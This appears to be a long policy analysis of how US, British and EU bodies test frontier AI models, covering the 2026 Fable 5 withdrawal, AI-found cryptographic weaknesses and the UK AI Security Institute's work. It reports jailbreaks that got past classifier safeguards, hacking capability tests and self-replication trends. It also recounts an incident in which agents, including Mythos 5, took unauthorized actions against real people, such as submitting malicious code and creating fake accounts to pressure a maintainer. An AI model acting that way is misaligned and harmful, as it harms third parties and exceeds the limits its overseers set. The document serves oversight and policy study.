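| Decide whether a model reaches the threshold | The director of the NSA | The National Cyber Director, the science adviser, CISA's director and, where appropriate, other Defense Department officials |
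| Design voluntary arrangements for early access | Treasury, NSA and CISA | The same officials as for the test |

A model that reaches the threshold becomes a "covered frontier model". Its developer can give the government access for up to 30 days before sharing the model with other trusted partners, and can help choose those partners. The order explicitly creates no mandatory licensing requirement. The agencies had until August 1 to finish the test and the access arrangements, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence*.

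The NSA is a sensible judge of hacking ability, because its staff can compare a model with attack tools that no outside laboratory has seen. But the threshold concerns only hacking, so the order would not cover a model that was mediocre at hacking but could help someone make a biological weapon, even though CAISI has specialists in both hacking and biological weapons.

NIST, which contains CAISI, has a say in designing the test, but the NSA's director isn't required to consult NIST about a particular model. According to the Center for AI Safety's *Anthropic Releases Fable, the US Government Restricts it*, reports suggested that some officials wanted national security work on AI to stay with the traditional security agencies. If those reports are right, CAISI lost the central role to other line agencies, not to the White House.

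### June 9 to 12: release and withdrawal

According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), the US government, Britain's AI Security Institute and several private groups helped the company test the model's safeguards in the weeks before launch. None found a universal jailbreak, a technique that gets around the safeguards for a wide range of dangerous requests. Anthropic didn't name the American agency, but CAISI had a testing agreement with the company and was probably involved. A source close to Anthropic said the company had told the government about the planned release several times and heard no objection, according to Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026).

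The NSA was apparently less comfortable. *The week that changed AI* (Herrera and Nolan, 2026) cites a Washington Post report that the agency was pressing for emergency export controls even before the release. Officials had approved a list of 111 organizations to receive an earlier version of Mythos, but Anthropic then added about 50 more, including a South Korean telecommunications company that officials suspected of having ties to China. A source close to Anthropic said it quickly cut off a telecommunications company when the government asked.

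Anthropic released Fable 5 and Mythos 5 on Tuesday, June 9. They share the same underlying model. Fable had strong safeguards and was for general use, while Mythos had fewer and went only to selected organizations for defensive security work.

That week, researchers at Amazon found a way around some of Fable's safeguards and told Anthropic. On Thursday, June 11, Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, was on a call with White House officials about something else and mentioned the finding. They suggested that he tell Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent. Jassy called Bessent the same day and added that he was worried about the hacking abilities of every company's frontier models. By Friday morning, at least five other companies had also called senior officials, Axios reported.

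Amazon had invested at least $13 billion in Anthropic, so it had little obvious reason to hurt the company. Still, the government received its main technical warning about Anthropic's product from another company, and Bessent, who took the call, does not directly oversee AI testing.

Officials spent much of Friday trying to persuade Anthropic to withdraw the model voluntarily. NDTV's *Inside 24-Hour Talks That Led White House To Act* lists Bessent, National Cyber Director Sean Cairncross, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick and several White House aides among those involved. None of those listed worked at CAISI or the NSA. An Anthropic source said the government called at 1 p.m. and gave the company 90 minutes to take both models down, citing a "national security threat" without giving further details.

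At 5:21 p.m., Anthropic received a letter from Lutnick requiring it to get a license before giving any foreign national access to either model. This included people living in the United States and some of Anthropic's own employees, because export law treats sharing controlled technology with a foreigner at home as an export. Anthropic had no reliable way to check its users' nationality, so by about 10 p.m. it had shut off access for everyone. According to Axios' *How the world's top AI models were revived* (2026), Trump had directed Lutnick to act, and when Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, realized that the models would have to go offline, Lutnick told him that this was the goal.

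### Whether anyone asked CAISI first

Jeffrey Kessler runs the Bureau of Industry and Security, which administers export controls within the Commerce Department. At a House hearing in July, he said that the decision had not gone through interagency review and didn't need to, according to S&P Global (2026). The departments of State, Defense and Energy review companies' applications for export licenses. Kessler said they don't have to sign off on "is-informed" letters like Lutnick's, which tell a company that it needs a license it didn't previously need.

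Representative Pramila Jayapal asked Kessler about Jassy's warning. He replied that the decision "wasn't based on a phone call" but on the government's evaluation of the risks. When pressed on whether his bureau had done its own analysis, he said that assessment was the job of CAISI, another part of the department. He did not say that CAISI had assessed Amazon's finding before the letter went out.

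An unnamed official told Axios that the government ran its own tests once it became clear that the issue needed attention, which could mean Thursday night or the following week. CAISI probably knew the model already and could have tried to reproduce Amazon's result in a few hours, before the letter was sent. But the letter came about a day after Jassy's call, and officials were demanding a shutdown well before then. They had time to confirm that the technique worked, but hardly enough to establish how much it would help an attacker.

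### What the two sides disputed

Anthropic objected that the finding was narrow. With Amazon's technique, the model had identified some software vulnerabilities and, in one case, written code showing how to exploit one. Anthropic later gave the same tasks to other models. According to its *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), several less capable models found the same vulnerabilities, and all eight that it tried could write the same demonstration, including Haiku 4.5, a small and much older model. Anthropic argued that if the government applied this standard to everyone, no company could release a frontier model.

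Anthropic was defending its own product, but many specialists agreed with it. Katie Moussouris, who runs the security company Luta Security, had read Amazon's report, which she received from Anthropic, not the government. She told Axios that the response seemed "way out of line" with the report's contents. More than a hundred cybersecurity leaders made a similar point in an open letter, according to the Atlantic Council's *The Fable 5 shutdown and the troubling precedent it sets*.

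The administration defended its action partly by criticizing Anthropic's behavior. A senior official blamed the company's "recklessness" in Fox Business' *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models*, and a source familiar with the calls said the company had brushed off the government's concerns. Several sources said the government had made clear that Fable would be the first test case for the new executive order. A source close to Anthropic replied that the company never refused to fix anything and had not received details of the problem. The two sides also disagreed about whether Amodei had been at a wellness retreat when officials tried to reach him.

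Better testing could also have settled a factual disagreement. Fox Business reported that the workaround gave access to the full hacking abilities of Mythos, while Anthropic maintained that it exposed none of the abilities that set Mythos apart. Testers could have given the model increasingly difficult hacking tasks, first with the workaround and then with the safeguards switched off, and compared the results. CAISI was equipped to do this, but if it did, the results aren't public.

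The government could have been right to worry even if Amazon's examples were harmless. Safeguards that fail on an easy task may also fail on a dangerous one, and Fable was available to a very large number of people. The safeguards relied on smaller AI systems called classifiers, which screen requests and block those that look dangerous. Anthropic had set them to block many harmless requests too, as a safety margin. It argued that Amazon's technique had got requests within this margin through, but not the dangerous ones. That is plausible, but it would take people who have studied these particular classifiers to judge whether the first kind of failure makes the second more likely. Neither a cabinet secretary nor Jassy could have judged that during a phone call.

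Officials may also have had other reasons. Albergotti reported in *White House's export limits on Anthropic linked to concerns about Chinese access* (2026) that the White House acted partly because it suspected that a group linked to China had gained access to Mythos. This would help explain why the letter covered Mythos 5, which had fewer safeguards to get around and wasn't available to the public. If so, even a thorough assessment of Fable's safeguards could have addressed only part of the government's concern. Fortune's *How a warning from Amazon led the White House to shut down* (2026) reported that Anthropic's earlier dispute with the Pentagon had raised suspicions of another motive, and that David Sacks rejected them.

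The legal basis was also doubtful. Charlie Bullock of LawAI, a research group, told Herrera and Nolan that the letter was "on very shaky legal ground" because the rules it relied on weren't designed for AI systems that people use over the internet.

### June 14 to July 1: the specialists' turn

Anthropic's senior technical staff reached Washington on Sunday, June 14. By Tuesday the talks had ended without a deal, but technical meetings continued. According to Axios' *Inside the White House's AI power center* (2026), Chris Fall, then CAISI's director, held some of these meetings and Cairncross held others. The NSA, the White House science office and the Treasury's chief information officer also took part.

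At this stage CAISI clearly had influence. A US official told Axios that Anthropic arrived hoping to prove it had already solved the problem, but CAISI and the NSA said its changes weren't good enough, and the company made more. The heads of various agencies then approved the result. On June 26 the government let Anthropic restore Mythos 5 to a group of American organizations, and Lutnick wrote that the talks had produced "significant progress", according to *Fable's return and fallout*. The government lifted the controls on June 30, and both models were back on July 1.

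Anthropic gave a more favorable account of CAISI's opinion, writing that the center's researchers had tested the old and new safeguards and agreed that both were "extraordinarily strong". Both accounts can be true, because strong safeguards can have a weakness that needs fixing. But if CAISI did think so highly of the old safeguards, officials would have benefited from hearing it on June 12. Because of the June halt to CAISI's public reports, outsiders know the center's view only from Anthropic and an unnamed official.

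For the fix, Anthropic trained a new classifier that blocks Amazon's technique more than 99 percent of the time but also blocks more of programmers' harmless requests. Someone had to decide that this tradeoff was worthwhile, and the public record doesn't show whether the agencies considered it.

In return for the models' release, Anthropic agreed to detect security risks proactively, report malicious activity and coordinate with the government on future models. It also said it would give government testers earlier access, help from its own staff and a large amount of computing power. Free computing is very useful to CAISI, which has about $15 million a year, but it also increases the risk of information capture, because CAISI would depend on Anthropic for the model, some of the expertise and the machines used for testing.

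### The limited release of GPT-5.6

Anthropic's talks affected OpenAI's plans, though OpenAI took no part in them. In early July, OpenAI's new model, GPT-5.6, was on hold while the company had daily technical discussions with the government. According to Sobhan (2026), in *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models*, the government asked OpenAI to offer the model only to vetted partners at first.

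The executive order had disclaimed licensing a month earlier. But after the Anthropic letter, an administration official told Axios that any model as capable as Mythos would have to go through the administration. Kessler made the threat fairly explicit at the July hearing, saying companies now knew that his bureau had "tools at our disposal" to limit a model's distribution if they didn't follow the order's procedure. Companies that have just seen a competitor lose its best product overnight are unlikely to test whether the request is really voluntary.

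It isn't public who judged that GPT-5.6 needed this treatment. The classified test wasn't due until August, so officials presumably relied on CAISI's existing tests, the NSA's tests, or what OpenAI told them. The government applied the same informal standard to a second company, which weakens the suspicion that it was singling out Anthropic, though OpenAI avoided a public shutdown.

### The December cryptography disclosures

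Cryptography protects bank transfers, private messages and software updates by relying on very hard mathematical problems. In July 2026, Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* described two attacks that the company's researchers had found with an AI model, one on HAWK, a proposed method for digital signatures, and one on a weakened version of AES, a widely used cipher. Neither attack affected systems in use, so the company could publish both.

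While testing unreleased models, researchers at Anthropic and OpenAI separately discovered flaws in the mathematics behind some of the internet's cryptography. The companies told the US government first and consulted it on what to disclose and when, according to the joint statement that Anthropic (2026) published on December 5. They said the weaknesses were not an immediate threat to the public.

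The NSA issued the first official warning on December 2, when it advised the operators of national security systems to "immediately accelerate" their move to post-quantum cryptography, a newer set of methods designed to resist attack by quantum computers. It said AI companies had disclosed discoveries affecting "some cryptographic systems currently in use". The disclosed weaknesses don't affect the post-quantum methods, which rely on different mathematics. Eight technology companies supported the government's call the same day in Anthropic's *Joint statement on transition to post-quantum cryptography* (2026).

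The Register reported that British officials soon confirmed that the discovery existed and affected cryptography now in use, but saw "no immediate threat" (quoted in Tsai, 2026, *NSA Post-Quantum Cryptography Advisory*). That assessment can be consistent with the NSA's warning that adversaries are already collecting encrypted material in the hope of reading it later. Information that must stay secret for 20 years needs better protection now, even if nobody can break the existing protection yet.

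### What in-house mathematicians made possible

The NSA has employed mathematicians to make and break codes since its founding in 1952. No public document shows what they did with the companies' findings, but with them on staff, the agency could assess a secret result without sending it to outside reviewers. In *Some notes about Anthropic's new results* (2026), the cryptographer Matthew Green explained that some attacks are easy to verify, because anyone can run the code and see whether it recovers a secret key. Other results are harder to verify because they make an attack faster but still far too slow to run. A computer can check a formal proof that such a method works, but an expert often still has to check that the right theorem was proved.

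Mathematicians at NIST had also prepared the replacement, opening a public competition for post-quantum methods in 2016, and NIST published the first standards in 2024. *NSA urges faster move to quantum-resistant encryption* (Otto, 2026) reports that the NSA already had a plan for adopting such methods in national security systems, with a deadline of January 1. The government could therefore tell people what to do about the weaknesses without describing them. In June it had no comparable standard for deciding when a jailbreak was serious enough to justify withdrawing a model.

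Having the right experts didn't ensure clear communication. On November 30, two days before the NSA's advice, Anthropic had announced a theoretical attack on post-quantum standards, the kind of cryptography the NSA was about to recommend. Independent cryptographers said the attack wasn't practical, and it was unrelated to the secret weaknesses, but the timing was confusing. *The world is not ending* (Caputo, Pantazi and Kay, 2026) reported that cryptocurrencies plunged and even cybersecurity experts struggled to tell how serious the threat was. The companies and the administration didn't issue coordinated explanations until December 5, when Jay Clayton, who leads the Super Intelligence Force, published a statement and the White House promoted the companies' account. A central adviser could have been useful earlier in the week, when several agencies and companies were each explaining part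 of the problem.

The companies haven't said which algorithms are affected, how they found the weaknesses or exactly when. Matthew Prince, chief executive of the internet company Cloudflare, had received a briefing and advised people to assume that two common families, RSA and elliptic curve cryptography, were at risk. His advice was precautionary and doesn't reveal what the weaknesses are. Without dates, outsiders can't tell how quickly the companies reported the problem or how long the NSA waited before warning anyone.

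Keeping the methods secret is reasonable because publishing them would help attackers. But the NSA also spies on foreign communications and can benefit from weaknesses that others haven't fixed. Documents leaked in 2013 suggested that it had deliberately weakened a NIST standard for generating random numbers, which NIST later withdrew. Britain's confirmation is therefore valuable as a second opinion, but its cyber agency is part of GCHQ, the British intelligence agency that works most closely with the NSA. An academic cryptographer with permission to see the findings would be a more independent check.

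In-house expertise may not be the main reason the December response was calmer than the June one. The NSA was giving advice that the companies supported, whereas Lutnick was taking away a company's product. Anthropic and OpenAI had also chosen to report their findings. If either had kept them secret, the NSA's mathematicians might have had nothing to assess.

### Proposals for a different evaluator

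The Atlantic Council article proposes making CAISI the government's lead evaluator by statute. Kessler's bureau could then restrict a model only after CAISI had made a written finding, and CISA would contribute threat information. The government would have to publish its criteria, including how serious a danger must be and how a company can appeal. In an emergency, the executive branch would need a written finding of broad, ongoing harm before ordering a company to suspend a widely used model. It would have to send the finding to the commerce and intelligence committees of both chambers within 48 hours, and the order would expire after 30 days unless new evidence justified renewing it.

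The written finding would have made the most difference in June. Someone at CAISI would have had to state what Amazon's technique let an attacker do that other models didn't already allow, and Anthropic could have contested the answer. The 30-day limit wouldn't have mattered, because the controls lasted less than three weeks. The 48-hour rule would have given Congress the evidence by the evening of June 14, as Anthropic's engineers were arriving in Washington.

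The article's case for CAISI is that a standards body working under public agreements is more transparent than a classified test. That was truer of CAISI before its reports were halted. A statute would need to protect publication as well as CAISI's role. CAISI would also need more money. Kessler's bureau was seeking $301 million for enforcement, about 20 times CAISI's total funding for 2026.

Companies share unreleased models with CAISI partly because it can't punish them, so they might share less if its findings could lead to a ban. The Atlantic Council article recognizes this and suggests that the threshold for a review shouldn't depend on what companies volunteer. But CAISI can't evaluate an unreleased model that it can't obtain, so the proposal would probably work only if Congress also required access. Biden's 2023 order included a scheme for the Commerce Department to collect developers'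 safety test results, but Trump discarded the scheme in January 2025, according to Just Security's *The Mythos Recall and Washington's Missing AI Safety Playbook*.

Anthropic is working with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and others on part of the missing standard, a scale for the severity of jailbreaks. It would measure how much a technique adds to what existing tools can do, how many kinds of attack it helps with, how much effort it takes to turn into a real attack, and how easily someone could discover it. These are sensible criteria, and an agreed scale would have given officials a better basis for debate in June. But the companies have an interest in scoring their own failures leniently, so the government would need its own people to check the scores and decide how high a score justifies intervention.

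Others want testers who are more independent of both the companies and the government. On June 10, two days before he received Lutnick's letter, Amodei called for mandatory testing by "a qualified third party" in four areas: cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control over AI systems, and AI that automates research and so speeds up the other risks. Federally funded research and development centers could do some of this work. Universities, nonprofits or companies run these centers for the government under long-term contracts. Examples include Los Alamos and a center run by the Institute for Defense Analyses that does mathematical research for the NSA.

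Such centers have several of the qualities an assessor would need. Federal rules allow them unusual access to sensitive government and company data, require them to avoid conflicts of interest, and generally bar them from competing with private firms for government contracts. They can usually pay more than a government agency, and many of their staff already have security clearances. They tend to keep people long enough to build up experience.

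It is easier to keep these centers independent of companies than of the government, because each gets most of its money from a sponsoring agency. In 1984 scientists at Los Alamos criticized Ashton Carter's skeptical paper on missile defense. They may have been right about some of the physics, but they weren't disinterested, because the missile defense program gave their laboratory work. A center that assessed AI models for the NSA could face similar pressure. If it also reported to Congress, it would at least have a second client that wanted to hear about mistakes.

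## Britain's AI Security Institute

Britain's AI Security Institute has more money and staff than CAISI, its counterpart, and publishes more steadily, but it has no more legal power. Most of the companies it depends on also answer to another government. The institute began in 2023 as a task force with direct access to the prime minister, then became part of the science and technology department. In July 2026 it moved back toward the center of government, to the Cabinet Office, which supports the prime minister and coordinates the other departments.

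### From a task force to a department and back

In April 2023 the government announced an initial £100 million for a task force on foundation models, the large general-purpose systems behind chatbots. The announcement was largely about helping Britain build and use these models, but by June the task force's main job was safety research. The Star's *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026) traces the institute to a 2023 Downing Street meeting between Prime Minister Rishi Sunak and the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. Sunak recalled the executives saying that the pace of development surprised even them. The meeting took place in May, after the funding was announced, but it may help explain how the government spent the money.

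Sunak chose Ian Hogarth, a technology investor, as chair. Hogarth reported directly to the prime minister and the technology secretary, an arrangement borrowed from the task force that had bought Britain's Covid vaccines. He had recently warned in the Financial Times about a race toward "God-like AI". He had also invested in dozens of AI companies, including Anthropic, so he agreed to measures to manage conflicts of interest.

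At the Bletchley summit in November 2023, Sunak made the task force permanent as the AI Safety Institute, within the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology. It has survived a change of governing party in 2024 and a change of prime minister in 2026, although no law required either new leader to keep it.

On July 22, 2026, Andy Burnham broke up the department and moved the institute to the Cabinet Office, along with responsibility for AI strategy and the government's own use of AI, according to the Cabinet Office's *Machinery of Government changes* (2026). Burnham's new AI Taskforce, separate from the 2023 one, sits even closer to him, in an office that combines Downing Street with the core of the Cabinet Office. In September ministers admitted that parts of the old department had still not been reassigned, as Koopman (2026) reported in *Government admits Burnham's Whitehall shake-up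 leaves tech policy in limbo*.

The move makes it easier for the testers to reach Burnham. The institute's directors can write to him publicly, as de Zoete and Burnikell (2026) did in *Letter to Prime Minister Andy Burnham from AI Security Institute*, which Downing Street published for the AI Security Institute (2026) on November 30. But the Cabinet Office now promotes AI throughout the civil service while housing the people who look for AI's dangers, the same two duties an American chief AI officer has.

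### Recruiting researchers

When Hogarth arrived, the department employed one full-time researcher on frontier AI. The task force soon hired people from the companies whose models it would test. Jade Leung, later the institute's chief technology officer, came from OpenAI. Geoffrey Irving, its chief scientist, had worked at OpenAI and Google DeepMind. By 2025 the institute had more than 100 technical staff.

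British rules let a department appoint people with rare skills for up to two years without the usual open competition, which suited a team that needed to hire quickly. Pay was above the normal civil service scales. In 2025 the institute advertised research jobs at about £65,000 to £145,000. At the top of that range, a special allowance for technical talent made up more than half of the pay.

Even so, £145,000 was worth roughly $195,000, about the maximum on the general US federal scale, so higher pay probably isn't the main reason the British institute outgrew CAISI. Its budget of about £66 million a year lets it hire many more people at similar rates. It could also offer researchers early access to unreleased models and priority on Isambard-AI, a public supercomputer in Bristol. *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act* (Cavanaugh and Camilleri, 2026) credits the institute with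 bringing top technical talent into government despite paying less than the private sector.

How well the institute keeps these people is harder to judge because there appears to be no public count of who leaves and where they go. Leung stayed in her full-time post for about three years, longer than a single two-year term. Henry de Zoete, previously Sunak's AI adviser in Downing Street, has replaced Oliver Ilott, a civil servant, as director, but none of this resembles the turmoil at CAISI.

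The institute exchanges people and money with AI companies, which creates some risk of capture. Anthropic and Amazon's cloud business both support the Alignment Project, a fund for outside research that the institute started in 2025. Sunak became a senior adviser to Anthropic after leaving office. The UK government's *Advice Letter Rishi Sunak Senior Advisor Anthropic PBC* describes him as "the driving force" behind the Bletchley summit and acknowledges that he made many decisions affecting the AI industry. By the time he took the job, he could no longer direct the institute's testers, but he still knew many of the people who could.

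There is no public evidence that the institute has softened a finding to please a company. Its published results include unflattering ones about Anthropic and OpenAI, the two companies it has worked with most closely.

### Testing Mythos and GPT-5.5

The institute was slow to gain access to unreleased models. In April 2024, five months after the Bletchley summit, Politico reported that most of the leading companies still hadn't let it test a model before release. In June 2026, a minister told the House of Lords that the institute was among "only a handful of organisations" to have had early access to both Mythos and Fable, according to Hansard's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026).

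The institute's hacking tests include 95 "capture-the-flag" tasks at four levels of difficulty. In each task, a model has to break into a deliberately vulnerable program or system to find hidden text. Two security companies, Crystal Peak Security and Irregular, helped write the advanced tasks, which include analyzing disguised malware and attacking cryptography. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 solved 71.4 percent of the expert tasks and 99 percent of those one level down, according to The Decoder's *GPT-5.5 matches Claude Mythos in cyber attack tests*. Anthropic's Mythos Preview, which the institute tested in April, scored slightly lower on the expert tasks.

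The difference between the two models may be due to chance, since only some of the 95 tasks are at expert level. The more important result is that a second company reached the same level so quickly. The institute concluded that Mythos's hacking ability was a byproduct of general improvements in reasoning, programming and working without supervision, rather than a one-off. If so, other models will probably acquire it too, even if their developers don't want it.

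Solving separate puzzles is easier than carrying out an entire attack, so the institute also builds simulated computer networks in which a model must complete a long sequence of steps. The institute acknowledges that these networks have no active defenders and that models aren't penalized for setting off alarms. A model that succeeds could therefore probably break into a badly defended organization, but its success is weaker evidence that it could break into a well-defended bank.

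### What the trends report found

In December 2025 the institute published the *Frontier AI Trends Report*, its first public overview of its results, based on more than 30 frontier systems. The table shows some of the changes, mostly from that report.

| Test | Earlier result | Later result |
|---|---|---|
| Hacking tasks at apprentice level | 9% solved in late 2023 | 50% in 2025 |
| Software tasks that take a person at least an hour | Under 5% solved in late 2023 | Over 40% in mid-2025 |
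| Simplified steps toward self-replication | 5% success in 2023 | 60% in 2025 |
| Open-ended biology questions | 40% below the score of experts with doctorates in 2022 | 60% above it in 2025 |

The biology result is less alarming than it looks, because the experts answered only 38 percent of the questions correctly. In a more practical experiment, people without scientific training tried to write instructions for recovering a virus in a laboratory. The odds of writing a feasible plan were 4.7 times as high for those who used a frontier model as for those who used only the internet, with a confidence interval of 2.8 to 7.9. If 20 percent of the internet group had succeeded, for example, that ratio would mean about 54 percent of the AI group had too. Writing a feasible plan is still much easier than carrying it out safely in a laboratory.

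The institute also measures a model's "time horizon", the length of task the model can complete with a given reliability, measured in hours of expert work. In November 2025 the institute estimated that the time horizon for hacking tasks was doubling every eight months, which means nearly threefold growth a year. By February 2026 it had revised the doubling time to 4.7 months, or nearly sixfold growth a year. It then found that Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 had significantly outperformed even the faster trend.

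An estimate that nearly halves in three months is an unreliable basis for forecasting, and the institute says its curve is not a prediction. But the errors so far have been in one direction. Tests before release can also underestimate a model's abilities because users later connect it to better tools. In late 2024, the best outside software raised success rates on a programming test by almost 40 percent over a basic setup.

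The institute's experts needed about 40 times as much effort to get around one model's safeguards as those of another model released six months earlier, but they found a way around the safeguards of every system they tested. The UK government's *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet* described "huge strides" but repeated that every system remained vulnerable.

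### Changes to safeguards and government policy

The companies' own accounts provide the best evidence that the institute has changed a product. In September 2025 OpenAI wrote that the British testers had sent it more than a dozen reports of ways around its protections against biological misuse, and that some of the reports led to engineering fixes or retrained classifiers. Anthropic wrote the same month that American and British testers had found a universal jailbreak that encoded harmful exchanges so that Anthropic's filters missed them. The company said it had redesigned its safeguards to address the whole class of attack instead of patching one example.

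Both companies benefit from appearing cooperative, and neither published enough detail for outsiders to verify the improvement. But they made specific changes after specific findings, which is more than most advisory bodies can show. The institute influenced them without any power to order a change, probably because the companies also wanted to find the flaws before an attacker did.

The clearest effect on ministers came in April 2026, after the institute tested Mythos Preview. The technology secretary and the security minister wrote an open letter warning businesses that new models could do hacking work that previously required rare expertise (Kendall and Jarvis, 2026, *AI cyber threats*). According to Wiggin's *Cyber security*, they relied on the institute's finding that Mythos was "substantially more capable at cyber offence" than any earlier model. Ministers might have written a similar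 letter anyway, because Anthropic had already announced what Mythos could do, but the institute's test meant they didn't have to rely on the company's claims. The letter placed no obligation on anyone, so it changed the government's advice more than its policy.

The results also gave Britain some standing abroad. Later that month, the technology secretary, Liz Kendall, said that many countries wanted to learn from the institute and that Britain would work on AI security with "middle powers" such as France, Germany and Canada (Reuters' *UK to work with other 'middle powers' on AI security, minister says* (2026)). Several foreign testing bodies, including some in the United States, already use Inspect, the institute's free software for running tests. This makes the British methods easier to check, even when the test questions are secret.

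In October 2026 the government said it would consider new rules on reporting serious AI incidents and near misses, and that the institute and the National Cyber Security Centre were working out how to respond if AI agents caused a major incident. The Cabinet Office's *Britain steps up national defences against growing AI risks* (2026) doesn't attribute these plans to a particular test, but the institute already had direct experience of such an incident by then.

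### The institute's own accident

On July 28, 2026, the institute's security team noticed unusual data leaving its research systems. Testers had given several models a hacking challenge with access to the open internet and some safety filters switched off. In 10 of 122 runs, an agent had taken unauthorized action against real people or organizations, according to the institute's *Incident Report*. In the worst case, Anthropic's Mythos 5 submitted malicious code to a software project and created fake accounts to pressure its maintainer into accepting the code.

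The AI Security Institute contained the incident within about an hour of discovering it and published an account a week later. Its *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident* (2026) reports that the incident caused no real-world harm. The institute improved its monitoring and the barriers around its tests in response to the criticism that its testing environment should have made such attacks impossible.

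It was a serious mistake for an organization meant to find dangerous behavior before the public encounters it. But the institute deserves credit for naming the model involved and disclosing its own failure at a time when the White House had told CAISI to pause its public reports.

### Limits on publication and scrutiny

The trends report doesn't name or compare companies. It states that one model's safeguards took 40 times as much effort to defeat as another's, but it doesn't identify the models, so a hospital or bank can't tell which one to avoid. The institute explains that it wanted to show general trends, and that it withholds details of high-risk tasks to prevent misuse. These explanations are reasonable, but the institute also needs companies' permission to test their models, which gives it a reason not to embarrass them. It has published results for some named models, including Mythos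 Preview and GPT-5.5.

Parliament has had some trouble getting access to the institute. In July 2026 the House of Commons business committee requested a meeting for its inquiry into AI and the workforce. The institute took almost two months to respond, then proposed a date during a parliamentary recess. In *Business and Trade Committee meeting*, Byrne (2026) complained that this was not how public institutions were supposed to work with Parliament. The delay overlapped with the July accident and the move to the Cabinet Office, which may explain it, but committee members can't easily judge confidential testing without questioning the people who do it.

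### From "safety" to "security"

In February 2025 the science and technology secretary, Peter Kyle, renamed the AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute. He said it would focus on serious risks such as cyberattacks, chemical and biological weapons, and crime, and would not deal with bias or freedom of speech. The Ada Lovelace Institute, a research group that studies AI's effects on society, objected to excluding bias. The announcement came days after Britain and the United States refused to sign the Paris summit's declaration, and some critics saw the announcement as an attempt to please the Trump administration.

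The institute's research changed less than its name did. Kyle told Parliament that risks might come "from the models themselves" as well as from malicious users (Kyle, in *Letter AI Security Institute*). The institute continued to study whether models could copy themselves or deliberately underperform on tests. The trends report also covered some social questions, such as political persuasion, and found that over a third of British people had used AI for emotional support or social interaction. However, people harmed by a biased hiring or benefits system lost a possible source of government research, which the institute's work on hacking can't replace.

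### Jade Leung's two jobs

Leung was both the institute's chief technology officer and the prime minister's AI adviser, under Keir Starmer and then Burnham, until she stepped back in September 2026. The Cabinet Office described both jobs as full-time.

The arrangement kept Leung close to the testing, but her work for the prime minister extended well beyond safety. The AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, credited her with establishing the AI Growth Zones that Matt Clifford's plan had proposed. She was therefore helping to attract investment from AI companies while leading the technical staff who looked for faults in their models. Nothing public suggests that this affected a test result, but a separate adviser for growth would have avoided the conflict.

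Leung now combines new roles at the institute and the AI Taskforce with a part-time fellowship at Stanford University's Hoover Institution. The first two roles preserve some of the connection between the testers and the center. That connection is weaker than before because a vice-chair doesn't run the daily research, but the change also leaves the job of promoting AI to someone else.

### Access through Washington

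On September 1, 2026, Anthropic launched Mythos 5.1 without first giving it to the institute. This was the first time the company had excluded the British testers from its pre-release tests, according to *Anthropic reportedly withholds access to Mythos 5.1 from UK safety testing body* (Kelly, 2026). Opposition politicians raised the matter in Parliament, where Burnham acknowledged that AI posed "risks to national security" (AJ Bell, *UK PM acknowledges AI "risks" as Anthropic expert warns of catastrophe*).

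The decision may not have been entirely Anthropic's. On September 24 Politico reported that the US National Cyber Director's office had asked OpenAI and Anthropic to keep new models from the institute until American officials had tested them. A senior official said the aim was to secure US systems first, and gave as a reason "because they're American companies" (Stan, 2026, *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests*). Anthropic had already said that only certain US organizations could use Mythos 5.1 and that it was working with the government to expand access. De Zoete publicly acknowledged that the institute didn't have the model.

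The British government got the policy reversed 17 days after the Politico report. Narayan had lobbied for the change and said he was "very confident" that Britain could test the latest models. Asked whether the arrangement would last, he said that a country relying on someone else's technology had to be "clear-eyed about the permanence of any outcome" (Stan (2026), in *UK to keep testing OpenAI and Anthropic models before release*). The gap in testing was longer. If the tests that resumed in October included Mythos 5.1, the institute received it about six weeks after launch, too late to find problems before the first customers did.

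Cavanaugh and Camilleri conclude that the institute should depend less on early access. They want it to do more research on verifying developers' claims and to help set standards for private British testing companies, an industry the government thinks could be worth nearly £20 billion a year by 2030. Both tasks would remain useful if Washington blocked early access again. But if the institute helped these companies win contracts, it would have an interest in their success and might hesitate to publicly criticise one for poor work.

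The institute can also fall back on open-weight models, which anyone can download. In the institute's hacking tests, these were 6 to 10 months behind the frontier in 2025, and the gap had narrowed by early 2026. Testing them would give Britain a delayed view of what the best closed models could do, but no information about those models' safeguards.

### The missing law

Labour promised in its 2024 manifesto to introduce "binding regulation on the handful of companies" developing the most powerful models. That November Kyle said the government would put the companies' voluntary testing agreements into law and make the institute an arm's-length body, more independent of ministers. The government had still not delivered the regulation by August 2026, as oliritchie pointed out in *Burnham should regulate AI at the model level*. Burnham has moved the institute to the Cabinet Office, which if anything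 brings it closer to ministers.

The October 2026 measures did not include a statute for the institute. The government may strengthen the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill to protect hospitals, utilities and other essential services from AI systems that escape human control. Narayan promised to "legislate wherever necessary". However, a duty to report incidents would not give the institute's testers a right to see a model before release.

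The AI Security Institute isn't publicly asking for powers over developers. In *Towards technical best practice for frontier AI development* (2026), it says it is "not seeking to mandate requirements" and wants to work with industry on practices that could later become formal standards. This may help it keep the companies' trust. But the institute also warns in the article that risks are now appearing during development, before a model is ready for release. A voluntary test shortly before launch would come too late to catch those risks.

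A law could protect the institute's budget, require regular reports to Parliament and make testing a condition of selling a model in Britain. The testing condition would give the institute considerable leverage over companies that wanted British customers. It would not have secured access to Mythos 5.1, because Anthropic wasn't offering the model to British customers. Parliament also couldn't overrule an American export control, so the institute would still need Washington's consent for the most restricted US models.

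## The European Union's AI Office

The European Union's AI Office can demand access to a model, and its parent body, the European Commission, can fine a developer that refuses. Britain's AI Security Institute can test a model only if the developer agrees. The office's specialists work alongside the officials who enforce the AI Act, the EU's main law on AI, much as the FAA's engineers work in the agency that certifies aircraft. But the enforcement powers took effect only on August 2, 2026, so there is far more evidence about how the EU built the office than about what it can achieve.

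### Staff and pay

The Commission, the EU's executive, set up the office in early 2024 inside its digital department. The office can't fine anyone in its own name. The Commission makes that decision, and its members are politicians nominated by the EU's national governments.

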